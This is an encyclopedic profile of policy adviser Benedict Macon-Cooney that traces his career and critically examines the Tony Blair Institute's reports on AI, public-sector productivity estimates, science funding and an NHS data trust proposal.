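# Benedict Macon-Cooney: his career and his policy work at the Tony Blair Institute

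## From the Treasury to chief policy strategist: what the biographical notes record

Benedict Macon-Cooney is a British economist and policy adviser who works on how governments should use and promote new technology, especially artificial intelligence. He is chief policy strategist at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded in 2016. He started as an economist at the Treasury, the country's finance ministry, and later worked in finance, in a prime minister's office in Southeast Asia and in the office of Rwanda's president. He also led New National Purpose, a series of reports on science and technology that began in 2023 under the names of Blair and William Hague, a former leader of the Conservative Party.

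The Institute publishes policy papers and advises governments, often by placing its own staff inside them. Blair formed it by merging several bodies he had set up after leaving office, including the Africa Governance Initiative, which had worked with African leaders since 2008. It is a not-for-profit company owned by Blair and funded by government contracts and donations, and by 2024 it was working in more than 45 countries. Much of its advice concerns the "delivery unit", a small team at the centre of a government that tracks progress on the leader's priorities, a method that dates from Blair's time in office. The Institute's *Experts* page lists policy staff and government advisers as separate teams, with Macon-Cooney on the policy side. He also did advisory work earlier in his career, but the record of it is less clear.

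Nearly everything public about Macon-Cooney's earlier career comes from the short biographical notes that conferences and publishers print beside a name. The speaker or the employer usually supplies the text. These notes are decent evidence that someone held a post, since former colleagues could easily contradict a false claim. They are much weaker evidence of rank and results, because they are written to recommend the speaker, and they seldom include dates. The sustainability publisher edie, for instance, says he "served at the top level of government". He was at the start of his career when he joined the Treasury, so the phrase probably describes the offices he worked in rather than his own grade.

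None of his published notes names a university or a degree.

### The Treasury, finance and two leaders' offices

Air Street Press' *Benedict Macon-Cooney (Tony Blair Institute) to speak at RAAIS 2025*, a profile written for a London conference on AI research, gives the fullest sequence of his early jobs. According to the profile, he began as a Treasury economist during the financial crisis, spent some time in finance, and then joined an "economic and government transformation programme" in an unnamed Southeast Asian prime minister's office. The profile lists his job in Rwandan President Paul Kagame's office last but introduces it with "also", so it could have come before or after the Southeast Asian one.

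A 2022 note on Macon-Cooney from Advertising Week, which runs conferences for the marketing industry, is the only one to record that he became a speechwriter at the Treasury as well as an economist. It does not name the ministers he wrote for. The author note in *Re-imagining the state* (Macon-Cooney, 2024), an article on science policy, records that he worked on the Treasury's response to the crisis. This is a stronger statement than the conference profile's, which only places him there "during" the crisis, but it does not specify which part of the response he worked on or how much he had to do with it.

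The table compares the main biographical notes, including one from *The state and technological revolution*, The Jordan Times' 2019 reprint of one of his essays.

| Note | Treasury | Finance | Work with foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jordan Times, December 2019 | Economist | No mention | No mention |
| Advertising Week, 2022 | Economist and speechwriter | No mention | Office of the President in Rwanda; "development issues in other countries" |
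| Macon-Cooney, March 2024 | Response to the 2008 crisis | No mention | Advice to foreign governments while at the Institute |
| Air Street Press, 2025 | Economist during the crisis | After the Treasury | Prime minister's office in Southeast Asia; Kagame's office |
| edie, undated | Economist | Financial services, no position in the sequence | Prime minister's office in Southeast Asia; Kagame's office |

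The biographical notes don't flatly contradict one another. They differ mostly in what they leave out, as happens when a biography is shortened for different programmes. Air Street Press and edie describe the Southeast Asian job in nearly identical words, which suggests that both worked from a single text, presumably his own or the Institute's. They therefore amount to one source for that job and for the period in finance, and neither gives an employer, a country or a year for either. Advertising Week's "development issues in other countries" may well refer to the same Southeast Asian work, but the phrase is too vague to confirm it.

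The notes do not make clear who employed him abroad. If it was the Institute, or one of the bodies that Blair merged into it, the overseas posts are part of his career with Blair; otherwise, they are experience he brought with him. Only the 2024 author note connects foreign governments with the Institute, and it names no country.

Rwanda would fit that description well. The Institute has advised the Rwandan government for years, helping it set up a Strategy and Policy Unit and a Government Action Coordination Unit, and working with its *imihigo* system of performance contracts. An Institute employee could truthfully describe such a job as working in the president's office, since the Institute tends to place its staff there. The 2024 note mentions only the Treasury and the Institute, which would make sense if he did the foreign work for the Institute. This is weak evidence, though, because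 the note also omits his time in finance, and an editor might have cut Rwanda to save space too.

The Southeast Asian post seems more likely to predate his work for Blair's organisations. Air Street Press presents it as his next step after finance, and the Institute opened its Singapore office only in 2021, when he had already worked on its technology policy for more than a year, though it may have had an earlier project in the region. The work itself, a transformation programme run from a prime minister's office, resembles the Institute's advisory business, but consultancies and civil services run such programmes too. He probably went to Southeast Asia before he joined Blair's organisations and to Rwanda through them, but no dated document confirms either, and he may have held both posts before he joined.

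### "Adviser to Tony Blair"

The note in The Jordan Times describes him as "an adviser to prime minister Tony Blair", presumably omitting the word "former". Without that word, a reader could easily think he advised Blair in Downing Street. Blair resigned as prime minister on 27 June 2007, and Macon-Cooney began his career at the Treasury during the crisis of 2008, under Blair's successor, Gordon Brown. Project Syndicate, the opinion publisher for which he wrote the essay, now calls him an "adviser to Tony Blair" on its author page, without mentioning an office.

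His role as an adviser is less clear. The 2019 wording suggests that he was advising Blair at the time, alongside his job at the Institute. The Project Syndicate page describes him as "a former economist at the UK Treasury and adviser to Tony Blair", where "former" may apply to both roles, which would make the advising an earlier, separate role. None of the notes mentions a post in a private office, when he advised Blair or on what subject.

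His work for an organisation that Blair owns and chairs is documented, as is his share in writing published under Blair's name. Phillips, who co-wrote the first New National Purpose report, lists him in *S&T* among the members of Blair's and Hague's teams who worked on it. That report came out more than three years after the 2019 note, so "adviser to Tony Blair" cannot originally have referred to it. The simplest reading is that the phrase described his work at the Institute in terms that a newspaper reader in Amman or London would recognise. He may also have had a more personal role, but there is no evidence of one in print.

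### Titles at the Institute, 2019 to 2023

His earliest dated title is head of Technology Futures, which appears under an essay that Project Syndicate published on 13 December 2019 and The Jordan Times reprinted two days later. In the essay, he argued that the technological revolution would require a new theory of the state. The exact date he joined the Institute is not on record. Blair registered it as a company in December 2016, so Macon-Cooney joined within the next three years, unless he arrived earlier through one of its predecessors.

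He was still head of Technology Futures during the coronavirus pandemic, when he appeared on a podcast hosted on Podbean to discuss two Institute papers on technology and the virus and the government's handling of the outbreak.

His next title was "Director of Science and Innovation" at the Institute, according to TechRound, a British news site for start-ups. TechRound quotes him in its coverage of *Supercharging UK Science and Innovation*, a collection of essays on research policy from The Entrepreneurs Network. He and Henry Fingerhut contributed a piece on an "Atlas Institute", which would draw up a roadmap for scientific discovery to direct attention to neglected areas of knowledge. The title probably dates from 2021. In July of that year, he and Sam Dumitriu, another contributor to the collection, published an article on a similar theme for Project Syndicate.

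By 2022 he was deputy executive director for technology and public policy, according to Advertising Week. Its note lists his main areas as biotechnology, clean technology and other "deep tech", meaning companies and products that depend on new science or engineering. He also ran the Institute's partnerships with outside bodies such as the Stanford Health Innovation Lab. The list omits artificial intelligence, which is a little surprising given how prominent it is in the notes of 2024 and 2025. He was already interested in it, though. In *Betting on the Future*, an Institute newsletter that seems to date from late 2021, he and his colleague Jess Northend asked whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, could become a technology as far-reaching as the steam engine. By 2024 his author note put AI ahead of biotechnology and clean technology, which was probably a change of emphasis. The Institute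 was also giving AI more attention in those years.

Macon-Cooney had the strategist's title by about the middle of 2023. He is listed as "Chief Strategist" above *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, 2023), an article named after the reports, which he wrote for OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open-source technology. In it he mentions the investor Ian Hogarth's appointment to lead the government's AI taskforce, which ministers announced in June 2023, so he finished the article in that month or later. The March 2024 author note has the full title, "Chief Policy Strategist", and the shorter version looks like an abbreviation rather than a different job.

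The notes show that he held each of these titles by a certain date, but not when he was appointed. He was running a technology unit in December 2019 and was the Institute's chief policy strategist about three and a half years later. edie describes the chief strategist as responsible for all of the Institute's policy output, from economic and fiscal policy to health, climate, energy and geopolitics. That description dates from some time after his appointment, so his remit in 2023 may have been narrower.

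## The reports on AI and the state, and the people he wrote them with

Macon-Cooney is a named author of the Institute's June 2023 report on AI. He was also on the team behind the first New National Purpose report, published four months earlier, and contributed to *Governing in the Age of AI*, a 2024 paper on public services. The reports' title pages are better evidence of what he worked on than his biographical notes, but they don't show who wrote which part.

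### Who wrote the 2023 reports

The Institute's web version of the February report, *Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain*, names no author besides Blair and Hague. Phillips lists himself, Macon-Cooney, Jess Northend, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Luke Stanley, Tom Westgarth and Jeegar Kakkad. Westgarth refers to "our report" in *Science and tech policy agenda*, a summary he posted online. Upcarta's profile page, *Tom Westgarth*, credits Rajkumar alone, which is hard to reconcile with both accounts. At least seven people therefore worked on the report besides the two politicians, and nobody has said how they divided the work. Hague's *Publications* page now lists seven reports in the series, the later ones on biotechnology, robotics, AI in science, biosecurity and quantum technology.

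Authorship of the June report, *AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain*, is clearer. Its title page lists four authors (Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth) and seven contributors. Macon-Cooney's name comes first, but both lists are alphabetical, so the order doesn't show that he led the work.

Phillips had the most experience of government. He is a neuroscientist who, according to Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, helped develop Britain's rapid Covid tests and create the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state funder of high-risk research. Research Professional News' *James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury ‘meddling’* reports that he was a special adviser to Boris Johnson from April 2020 to September 2022. Westgarth had worked on technology policy at Oxford Insights, a consultancy. Stanley had been on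 the February team, but neither the title page nor Phillips's list gives his job.

Phillips probably shaped the AI report's chapters on research, since its footnotes cite two of his essays. It is harder to tell which parts Macon-Cooney wrote, but he represented the report on the panel that launched it at London Tech Week.

### The first report: a central unit, public AI and a procurement agency

In the February report, Macon-Cooney and his colleagues argued that Britain would fall behind the United States and China unless it rebuilt the state around science and technology. They wanted a new unit, modelled on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, that would span Number 10 and the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government. The unit would write a single research strategy for the whole government, advise the prime minister directly, prepare the meetings of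 the cabinet committee on science, and use the prime minister's authority to remove obstacles in departments. They welcomed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created that month, but thought it was too far from the centre of government and lacked many of the powers it needed.

They also wanted to take decisions away from the Treasury. Scientists' judgement would replace Treasury business cases for research programmes, and the main funding agencies would get budgets lasting seven to ten years. The complaint about "policymaking by accountant" is striking from a team that included a former Treasury economist, though it matches what Phillips was saying elsewhere. According to Research Professional News, he warned that government micromanagement could hamper ARIA.

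The most ambitious proposal was for "sovereign" AI, meaning general-purpose systems controlled by the British state. The team thought such systems would soon underpin public services, and that relying wholly on outside suppliers would put security and the economy at risk. The government would first buy systems from a consortium of British firms while setting up an elite public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind, with supercomputers partly reserved for training the state's own language models.

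This idea was soon scaled back. In June 2023 the AI report suggested that the state fund an open language model for researchers, and gave £1.5 million as the cost of training a comparable one. *Governing in the Age of AI*, eleven months later, proposed just two specialised models, one for legislation and one for national security, with commercial models used for most other tasks. I think the change was sensible. The February report had already noted that private companies were spending billions of dollars on such systems, and a new government laboratory would have struggled to keep up.

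The third element, an Advanced Procurement Agency, lasted longer, and the Institute proposed it again in both later papers. New companies often cannot sell to government because officials prefer established suppliers and fear being blamed for a failure. The agency would buy risky products early, try them on a small scale, and help departments adopt the ones that worked. A programme manager might, for example, test a diagnostic tool in one hospital trust or an AI tutor in a single classroom. The agency would control less than 2 per cent of public procurement spending, so most of its purchases could fail without great loss. It was modelled partly on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had ordered Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would succeed. The analogy is imperfect because tools for teachers or caseworkers often lack the clear test of success that a vaccine has.

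### The AI report, and what governments did

The June report opened with a warning that AI could be the hardest policy problem any government had faced. Much of the report was about the state's lack of expertise. Macon-Cooney and his co-authors wanted the government to dissolve its AI Council, an advisory body, and listen more to the companies building AI. They also wanted the head of the new Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers had launched that April with £100 million, to report directly to the prime minister.

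The British government was planning a £900 million exascale supercomputer, able to perform a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026, as well as a research resource of 3,000 specialised AI chips. The report estimated that OpenAI had used ten times as many chips to train one model, and that the British state in 2026 would have roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. It called for 30,000 chips, and for exascale capacity within a year, rented if necessary. Under its proposals, researchers who wanted a larger share would face more outside scrutiny, and laboratories would have to report very large training runs. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training details, so the comparisons rest on outside estimates.

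Governments moved in the same direction, but slowly. In August 2024 Keir Starmer's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans, including an exascale machine in Edinburgh. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers, followed in January 2025 and set a target of expanding the national research resource at least twentyfold by 2030. That is close to the scale proposed in the 2023 report, but years later than the report recommended. The government restored up to £750 million for Edinburgh in June 2025, and Isambard-AI, a Bristol supercomputer with 5,448 chips, opened fully the following month.

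Sentinel was a proposed national laboratory that would test advanced AI systems, work out how to control them, and advise regulators. It would keep up with the most capable models without trying to surpass them. Companies would submit their models for examination, voluntarily at first and perhaps later by law. Other countries could join, and within five years Sentinel would become the "brain" of an international regulator resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency. The reasoning was that nobody yet knew how to test such systems properly, so rules written without research would be empty.

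They also said that an expert from the industry should lead the laboratory, which would need ARIA's freedom from normal civil service rules, tight information security and enough money to work at the frontier. As a guide to the scale, they cited DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year before it merged with Google's other AI team. They said it would be better not to fund Sentinel at all than to give it too little to make a difference.

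The AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched in November 2023 and Labour renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, does much of this work. It employs technical specialists, tests leading models, and cooperates with similar bodies abroad. But it has no legal power to demand access, and it is neither a regulator nor the brain of one. It also grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which was already running when the report appeared and which the authors treated as separate from Sentinel. Its resemblance to Sentinel is therefore weak evidence that ministers followed the report.

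**Regulation.** The authors wanted Britain to diverge from the European Union's AI Act but let British companies opt into assessment against EU standards so that they could export. Britain would broadly follow American standards in the near term and set up its own AI regulator, alongside Sentinel, in the medium term. They also called for a UN framework on the most urgent dangers, and for governments to consider banning AI that could copy itself or help to make biological weapons. They thought that highly capable agents, which act on their own, might be too dangerous to permit.

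Britain stayed outside the EU's approach, but that was already government policy before June 2023. Sunak left AI to existing regulators. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but had introduced no bill for them by the end of 2025. Britain made little progress on the regulator, which was the harder half of the proposal.

The report's sharpest criticism was of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The authors wrote that it had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" and that its AI strategy barely mentioned large language models. They argued that funding was only part of the explanation, since Mila, a Canadian institute, and EleutherAI, an open-source group, had done notable work on small budgets. They wanted to wind down the institute's AI functions and give the funding to Sentinel, leaving the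 institute to work on "digital twins", computer models of real systems.

Ministers did not do that. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, instead told the Turing Institute to concentrate on defence and national security, and he put its future funding in question. By then many others had criticised the institute too.

The investor Nathan Benaich, who joined Macon-Cooney on the launch panel, agreed with the report about compute and the Turing Institute. In Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* he called it "well-worth reading in full", though he was not a detached reader, as he had reviewed the February report. The report listed loss of control to systems smarter than humans among the risks of AI, but Benaich was much less worried and objected that nobody had shown how current technology could lead to that. He thought Britain was right to rely on existing regulators.

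The movement of people between the Institute and government is better documented than any borrowing of ideas. Eight months before his own plan came out, Clifford reviewed *Governing in the Age of AI*, which repeated the call for 30,000 chips. He certainly knew the argument, but he had already advised Sunak on AI and could easily have reached the same view without the Institute. Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, found that the Institute had placed senior staff in DSIT and that Faculty had embedded an employee there. In one case the Institute hired the civil servant leading the government's AI programme and seconded them back to the same job. OpenUK records a similar overlap in the career of Laura Gilbert, who created the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. After leaving government in January 2025, she took a role that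 included a day a week at the Institute and another at DSIT. These arrangements gave the Institute access, which could well have led to influence, but they don't show that any particular proposal became policy because of that access.

Jade Leung's appointment also partly matched the plan for dedicated technology advisers beside the prime minister. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, splits her time between the institute and Number 10 and reports directly to Starmer and the technology secretary. One part-time adviser is much less than the unit the February team described.

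### *Governing in the Age of AI* and the £40 billion

The Institute and Faculty jointly published the first *Governing in the Age of AI* paper in May 2024, a few weeks before the general election. ICTlogy's bibliography page *Westgarth, Tom* lists Alexander Iosad, David Railton and Tom Westgarth as the paper's authors. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Iosad, 2024) names eleven contributors, with Macon-Cooney first and Kakkad second. The list is not alphabetical, so his place may reflect seniority, but a "contributor" could have done anything from drafting a chapter to commenting on a draft.

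The paper's plan for 2030 had three parts: a digital assistant for every citizen, AI helpers for every official, and a "National Policy Twin", a model of the country on which ministers could test policies. An "AI Mission Control" in Number 10 would run the effort. Labour later merged the government's main digital teams, including the incubator, but put them in DSIT rather than Number 10.

Faculty also supplied some of the paper's evidence, and the contributors include Paul Maltby, whom the 2023 AI report had thanked as a member of Faculty's staff. For example, Faculty reported that AI had enabled analysts at a research firm to review 20 interview transcripts a day instead of three. The paper applied the same gain to the government's 700 to 800 consultations a year, which cost about £80 million, and estimated a saving of £65.8 million. But consultation responses are a different kind of document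 from interview transcripts, and Faculty sells AI to government. The paper also advised departments to bring in private AI firms for most of the tools they would need. The figures could still be right, but they needed an outside check.

The paper's main claim was that AI could gain the public sector £40 billion a year. The table shows the calculation, and its last row comes from subtracting the paper's figures.

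| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public-sector staff costs in 2022/23, excluding local government | £176.2 billion |
| Share of tasks that AI could automate | About a third |
| Annual gain once fully in place | £58 billion |
| Total gain for 2025–2029, phased in and adjusted for inflation | £199.7 billion |
| Total cost over five years, at the top of the range | £9.2 billion |
| Average annual gain before costs | £40 billion |
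| Average annual gain after costs | £38 billion |

About half of the cost, £4.7 billion, was for computing capacity. The rest, up to £4.4 billion, covered linking data, building tools, hiring specialists and developing the two government models. Iosad and his co-authors describe the £40 billion as what remains after costs, but £199.7 billion divided by five is already £40 billion before any costs are subtracted. Correcting this would lower the figure by only about £2 billion a year. They also exclude from the total the replacement of old computer systems, which they thought might cost another £10 billion over five years, because they expected lower maintenance bills to cover it.

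The bigger weakness is the figure of a third, which comes from an internal analysis by the Central Digital and Data Office, a government technology team, that the National Audit Office had cited. The paper describes it variously as the share of public-sector tasks that AI could "improve", of routine government tasks that it could "replace", and of tasks that it could "automate". Only replacement or full automation would justify counting a third of the pay bill as a gain. Even then, a third of tasks need not take up a third of paid time, and routine work in government offices is a poor guide to nursing or policing, which the £176.2 billion also covers. The paper cites an Institute for Public Policy Research estimate of £24 billion a year for generative AI in public-sector jobs, less than half of its own £58 billion.

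Saving time also doesn't necessarily save money. The authors suggested that AI marking and lesson planning could spare teachers in England 12 hours of unpaid overtime a week. Teachers would benefit, but schools don't pay for those hours, so the state would save nothing directly. Elsewhere, the pay bill falls only if employers cut staff or hire fewer people. Otherwise the gain has to come as better or faster services, which are much harder to price.

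### The dispute over asking GPT-4

Critics made a different complaint about the Institute's next estimate, in *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public Sector Workforce*, which Blair launched on 9 July 2024, days after Labour won the election. Dunton (2024) reported in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* that the paper found AI could save about 20 per cent of workforce time, worth £10 billion a year by the end of the new parliament, with the loss of 1.15 million jobs over two parliaments. If edie's description of Macon-Cooney's post already applied in 2024, he had some responsibility for the paper, whether or not he worked on it.

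The researchers started from O\*NET, an American database of about 20,000 work tasks, and had to decide which tasks AI could help with. Card explains in *Credible Estimates and Open Science* that they thought asking human experts about each task would make the analysis "intractable", and used GPT-4 instead. Card found this odd, because they had dismissed an earlier OpenAI study partly on the grounds that language models are "mysterious" and "not deterministic". That study had at least used human raters as well as GPT-4.

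A column in the Taipei Times (2024) called ChatGPT a "dubious source" for the claim that AI could do 40 per cent of public-sector work. *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study* quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, comparing the method to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. It also reports criticism of the Institute's donors.

The Institute replied within days. *The Tony Blair Institute did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results* (2024) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Institute's approach built on "previous academic papers and empirical research". This fairly answers the crudest version of the charge, since GPT-4 rated individual tasks and the researchers then calculated the savings from those ratings. But it doesn't answer Card's objection, which would be much weaker if people who do these jobs had rated a sample of the tasks and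 largely agreed with GPT-4. The statement offered no such comparison.

Using human raters would not have removed every problem. The New Statesman pointed out that the OpenAI study's task-by-task method put clergymen among the workers most exposed to language models, but a job that is mostly writing and speaking can still depend on a particular person doing it.

The May paper did not rely on GPT-4's judgement for its "third", so Card's criticism does not apply to it. But the two estimates are hard to reconcile. In May the Institute put the average gain for 2025 to 2029 at £40 billion a year, and in July it put the saving at the end of roughly the same period at £10 billion. Part of the gap may come from the May figure counting productivity and the July figure counting the wage bill. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what a finance minister could have spent.

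## What he has argued under his own name

In his signed articles from 2019 to 2024, Macon-Cooney generally argued that technology is changing the economy faster than governments adapt, and that politicians should rebuild the state around it instead of arguing about how big the state should be. His proposals became more specific over those years, and more of them concerned AI. Most of the articles are short opinion pieces, three of them for Project Syndicate. Advertising Week lists Wired, Discourse Magazine and Prospect among his other outlets. He signed several of the articles with colleagues, and some repeat the Institute's proposals, so they are better evidence of what he was prepared to defend than of which ideas were originally his.

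### Technology and the state, 2019 to 2023

In his December 2019 essay, Macon-Cooney (2019) compared the digital revolution with Britain's Industrial Revolution. In his account, the landowning aristocracy first responded to industrialisation with extreme laissez-faire, which protected its privileges, and most reforms were responses to crises. Collective action started to widen ordinary people's freedom only with the rise of the Liberal Party and thinkers such as Leonard Hobhouse. He thought politics had reached a similar point. The right had turned to nationalism and the left to state control, and very few politicians were talking about using technology to improve society. He called his view "conditional optimism" and accepted that the internet had helped extremists and given authoritarian governments stronger tools of control.

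In the essay, he wanted an "agile" state and named education, health care and climate as areas for new approaches, but he proposed no particular reform. The historical comparison is also less encouraging than he made it sound. Hobhouse published *Liberalism* in 1911, nearly eighty years after the Great Reform Act of 1832, so Britain took several generations to reach its new political settlement. If the comparison holds, a government that reorganises itself early could easily pick the wrong model.

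The July 2021 article with Sam Dumitriu was more practical. Khaleej Times reprinted it as *UK must work on its post-Brexit science and technology strategy*, with an author note that already gave Macon-Cooney's title as deputy executive director. He and Dumitriu argued that a country of Britain's size had to get more out of each pound by taking bigger risks and trying new ways of awarding grants. The government planned to raise public research spending to £22 billion a year, while the US Senate had just passed a bill promising $250 billion for emerging technologies.

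Their main example was Fast Grants, an American scheme that funded emergency research during the pandemic. Scientists could apply in less than 30 minutes and heard back within 48 hours, and the scheme gave $50 million to 260 projects in its first year. It showed that funders can decide quickly, but it is weaker evidence that quick decisions pick better science, especially outside an emergency. Dumitriu and Macon-Cooney also wanted Britain to offer long-term fellowships to a few promising researchers each year, and to use its freedom from EU rules to become an early adopter of drone delivery, lab-grown meat and driverless vehicles.

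He was warmer towards Europe by 2023. *Post-Brexit UK Needs a Pro-Tech Science Policy*, which he signed with James Phillips and Luke Stanley for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, promoted the first New National Purpose report. The three urged Britain to work with the EU through its research programme Horizon, its nuclear research programme Euratom and its Earth observation programme Copernicus, and to set AI standards with Brussels and Washington. A country can join research programmes and still write its own product rules, so this was a change of emphasis, not a reversal. Britain rejoined Horizon and Copernicus in January 2024 but stayed out of Euratom's research programme. They also called for a secure digital ID and for schools to treat ChatGPT as an opportunity.

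That August he and Tone Langengen, a senior policy adviser at the Institute, wrote an article on climate change, which Eco-Business reprinted as *Closing the clean tech gap*. They wrote that Britain produced about 1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and China more than 30 per cent, and they expected Britain's share to fall to 0.6 per cent by 2030. They concluded that Britain could do more for the climate by developing technology for other countries to use than by decarbonising at home as fast as possible, whatever the cost. Because China already led in cheap solar panels and electric cars, they argued, Britain and the EU should concentrate on unsolved "last-mile" problems, including how to cut emissions from cement and other industries that are hard to clean up.

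They still wanted European governments to meet their emissions targets. But they underrated how much innovation comes from cutting emissions at home. Countries often make a technology cheap by installing a lot of it, as Britain helped to do with offshore wind. Decarbonising the British power sector is one way engineers would learn the methods that Britain would export under the article's proposal.

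### *Re-imagining the state* and the companies it was meant to produce

Macon-Cooney's fullest signed statement is the March 2024 article *Re-imagining the state*. He alone signed it, but he built it from the three New National Purpose reports published by then, so most of its proposals are the Institute's.

Macon-Cooney argued that companies were already using AI to invent products and change how they worked, while government was missing the same opportunity. He therefore wanted ministers to recruit more engineers, scientists and technologists, and to change how the state develops, buys and adopts technology. He doesn't say so, but the two reforms depend on each other, because officials need technical knowledge to judge an unfamiliar company's product.

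He then turned from the state to the economy, with the line "Our industrial strategy is AI." An industrial strategy usually favours certain sectors, but he saw advances in science and technology as a way to raise growth across manufacturing, materials, clean technology and cybersecurity together. The line overstates AI's place in his own programme. Seven months earlier he and Langengen had ranked clean technology alongside AI and biotechnology, and much of the March article is about biotechnology, where he wanted public money for laboratories as well as for AI.

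One of these would be a Laboratory of Biodesign, which would design, build and test new molecules and treatments under one roof, at a stage too early for commercial investors. It would be the first model for a wider network of "Disruption Innovation Labs", which would combine AI with 15 other disciplines. In an ordinary university laboratory, a senior scientist wins grants and hires graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts. Macon-Cooney did not want the new laboratories to rely on that arrangement. They would have core funding on the scale of their leading international competitors and bring together large numbers of scientists and engineers. He also expected them to train researchers and start companies.

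He took the model from Bell Labs, Xerox PARC, Google DeepMind and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. All four did remarkable work, but they had rich, patient owners. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, and the endowment of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute pays for Janelia. A British laboratory would depend on ministers, whose priorities change. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which he credits with 12 Nobel Prizes, is probably the better precedent, because the British state has funded it for decades.

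The last step was to keep the resulting companies in Britain. He complained that it was a major exporter of technology and that the United States was a main beneficiary. He proposed merging the Pension Protection Fund, which pays pensions when an employer fails, with NEST, a state-backed workplace scheme, to create a large investor. He also wanted the state-owned British Business Bank to invest more in start-ups that a leading venture firm had already backed, and to refuse to prop up older companies struggling to raise capital.

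He returned to the subject in *AI will produce Britain's first trillion-pound company*, an article for the London business newspaper City AM. The web page has no date, but he mentions that Microsoft had announced a London AI hub "yesterday", which puts the article at about 8 or 9 April 2024. He was responding to a complaint in the Sunday Times that Rishi Sunak's AI strategy would win no votes, and argued that AI would have its biggest and fastest effects on the issues voters care about most: waiting lists, health and schools.

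The headline is bolder than the text, where he wrote only that it would take "a brave person" to bet on a company outside AI. His examples of home-grown firms now look weak. Helsing, his choice for defence, is German, and Recursion, an American company, took over the drug-discovery firm Exscientia in November 2024, a good example of the problem he had described in March.

He also claimed that some early tools from the government's Incubator for AI had returned around 200 times their cost, against a target of 3.55 times. He gave no method or source, and a few successful tools are weak evidence of what the average one will return. In the same passage he used the disputed "third of tasks" figure in its strongest form, as the share AI could automate, and credited it to the National Audit Office.

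### The NHS Data Trust

The most contested proposal in the March article came from *Leading the Biotech Revolution*, the New National Purpose report of January 2024. It proposed a Data Trust that the NHS would control and mostly own, working with "trusted external partners". The trust would run a central platform where companies, universities and charities could access anonymised, mostly nationwide patient data. Large companies would be among the customers, and tiered prices would benefit small British firms, charities and academics. The profits would be reserved for investment in the NHS, which would also get better and more affordable access to treatments developed from the data.

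Alongside the trust, Macon-Cooney wanted personal healthcare accounts in which "each of us own and control our data". He didn't explain how the accounts would work with the trust, or whether patients could keep their records out of it. An easy opt-out might make the data less complete and less valuable, but without one patients would have much less control than he promised.

Privacy campaigners objected as soon as the report appeared. In Big Brother Watch's *Tony Blair calls on NHS to sell off patient data* (2024), the group's Madeleine Stone called medical privacy "the bedrock of public health" and pointed out that patients and doctors had already forced ministers to retreat from similar plans. Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair Institute calls for creation of NHS Data Trust* describes one of them, Care.data, a 2013 plan to collect GP records in a central database. The government scrapped it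 after a privacy campaign and a critical review. Care.data failed for lack of public confidence even though it had no commercial aim, so a trust that sells access would probably need more confidence than Care.data did.

The strongest objection is to the word "anonymised". Understanding Patient Data (2024), an organisation that works on the use of health records, warned about health data in general that it is "usually impossible to keep data useful but entirely anonymous". Removing a name leaves dates, places and diagnoses, and a rare combination of them can identify someone. Removing those details too makes the data less useful for research. Secure systems that let researchers analyse records without taking copies reduce the risk, but many patients would still regard the data as theirs.

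Macon-Cooney published his article after Stone's criticism but didn't respond to it directly. He came closest when he promised "a transparent governance model that puts the public at the centre". Good governance could limit who uses the data and for what, but it would not make the records anonymous. He also didn't say whether customers would take data away or work on it inside the trust's own system, which is the detail that matters most here.

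Ministers later adopted something close to his single point of access. In April 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust announced a Health Data Research Service worth up to £600 million, which would give researchers one secure route to NHS data but could do so without making the profits he had in mind.

The Institute's donors made its AI proposals easier to attack. In *Tony Blair*, a hostile 2024 column for Scoop, the academic Binoy Kampmark says Larry Ellison donated $33.8 million in 2021 and promised another $49.4 million for 2022. Ellison co-founded Oracle, a software company whose products include health-record systems. Kampmark quotes Macon-Cooney as saying, "There is no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced." Ringfencing controls what a particular gift pays for. It does less to stop an organisation from being generally reluctant to upset a large donor, and that reluctance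 is hard to prove or rule out from outside.

### AI risk and regulation

Macon-Cooney's clearest signed statement on regulation is his 2023 article for OpenUK. He thought it "too soon to lay out a definitive plan" for regulating AI, and wanted research and regulation to develop together through a national effort to test AI for safety. He was firmer about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and change. Researchers at Stanford had used Meta's LLaMA to build a model resembling GPT-3 for $600. He feared that without such openness, a few companies would control the technology and keep most of the gains, but he accepted that open models could give "bad actors" powerful tools.

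As a compromise, he proposed giving people access to the most advanced models through an API, which lets users send requests to a model on its owner's computers. The owner can refuse dangerous requests or cut off a user. But this is not open source in any useful sense, because users cannot inspect the model or run it themselves. The same few companies also stay in charge, so his compromise gives up much of the protection against concentrated power that he wanted from openness.

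He also criticised the EU for weakening open-source developers through its draft AI Act. Legislators partly addressed that concern in the final 2024 version, which exempts many open models from some documentation duties.

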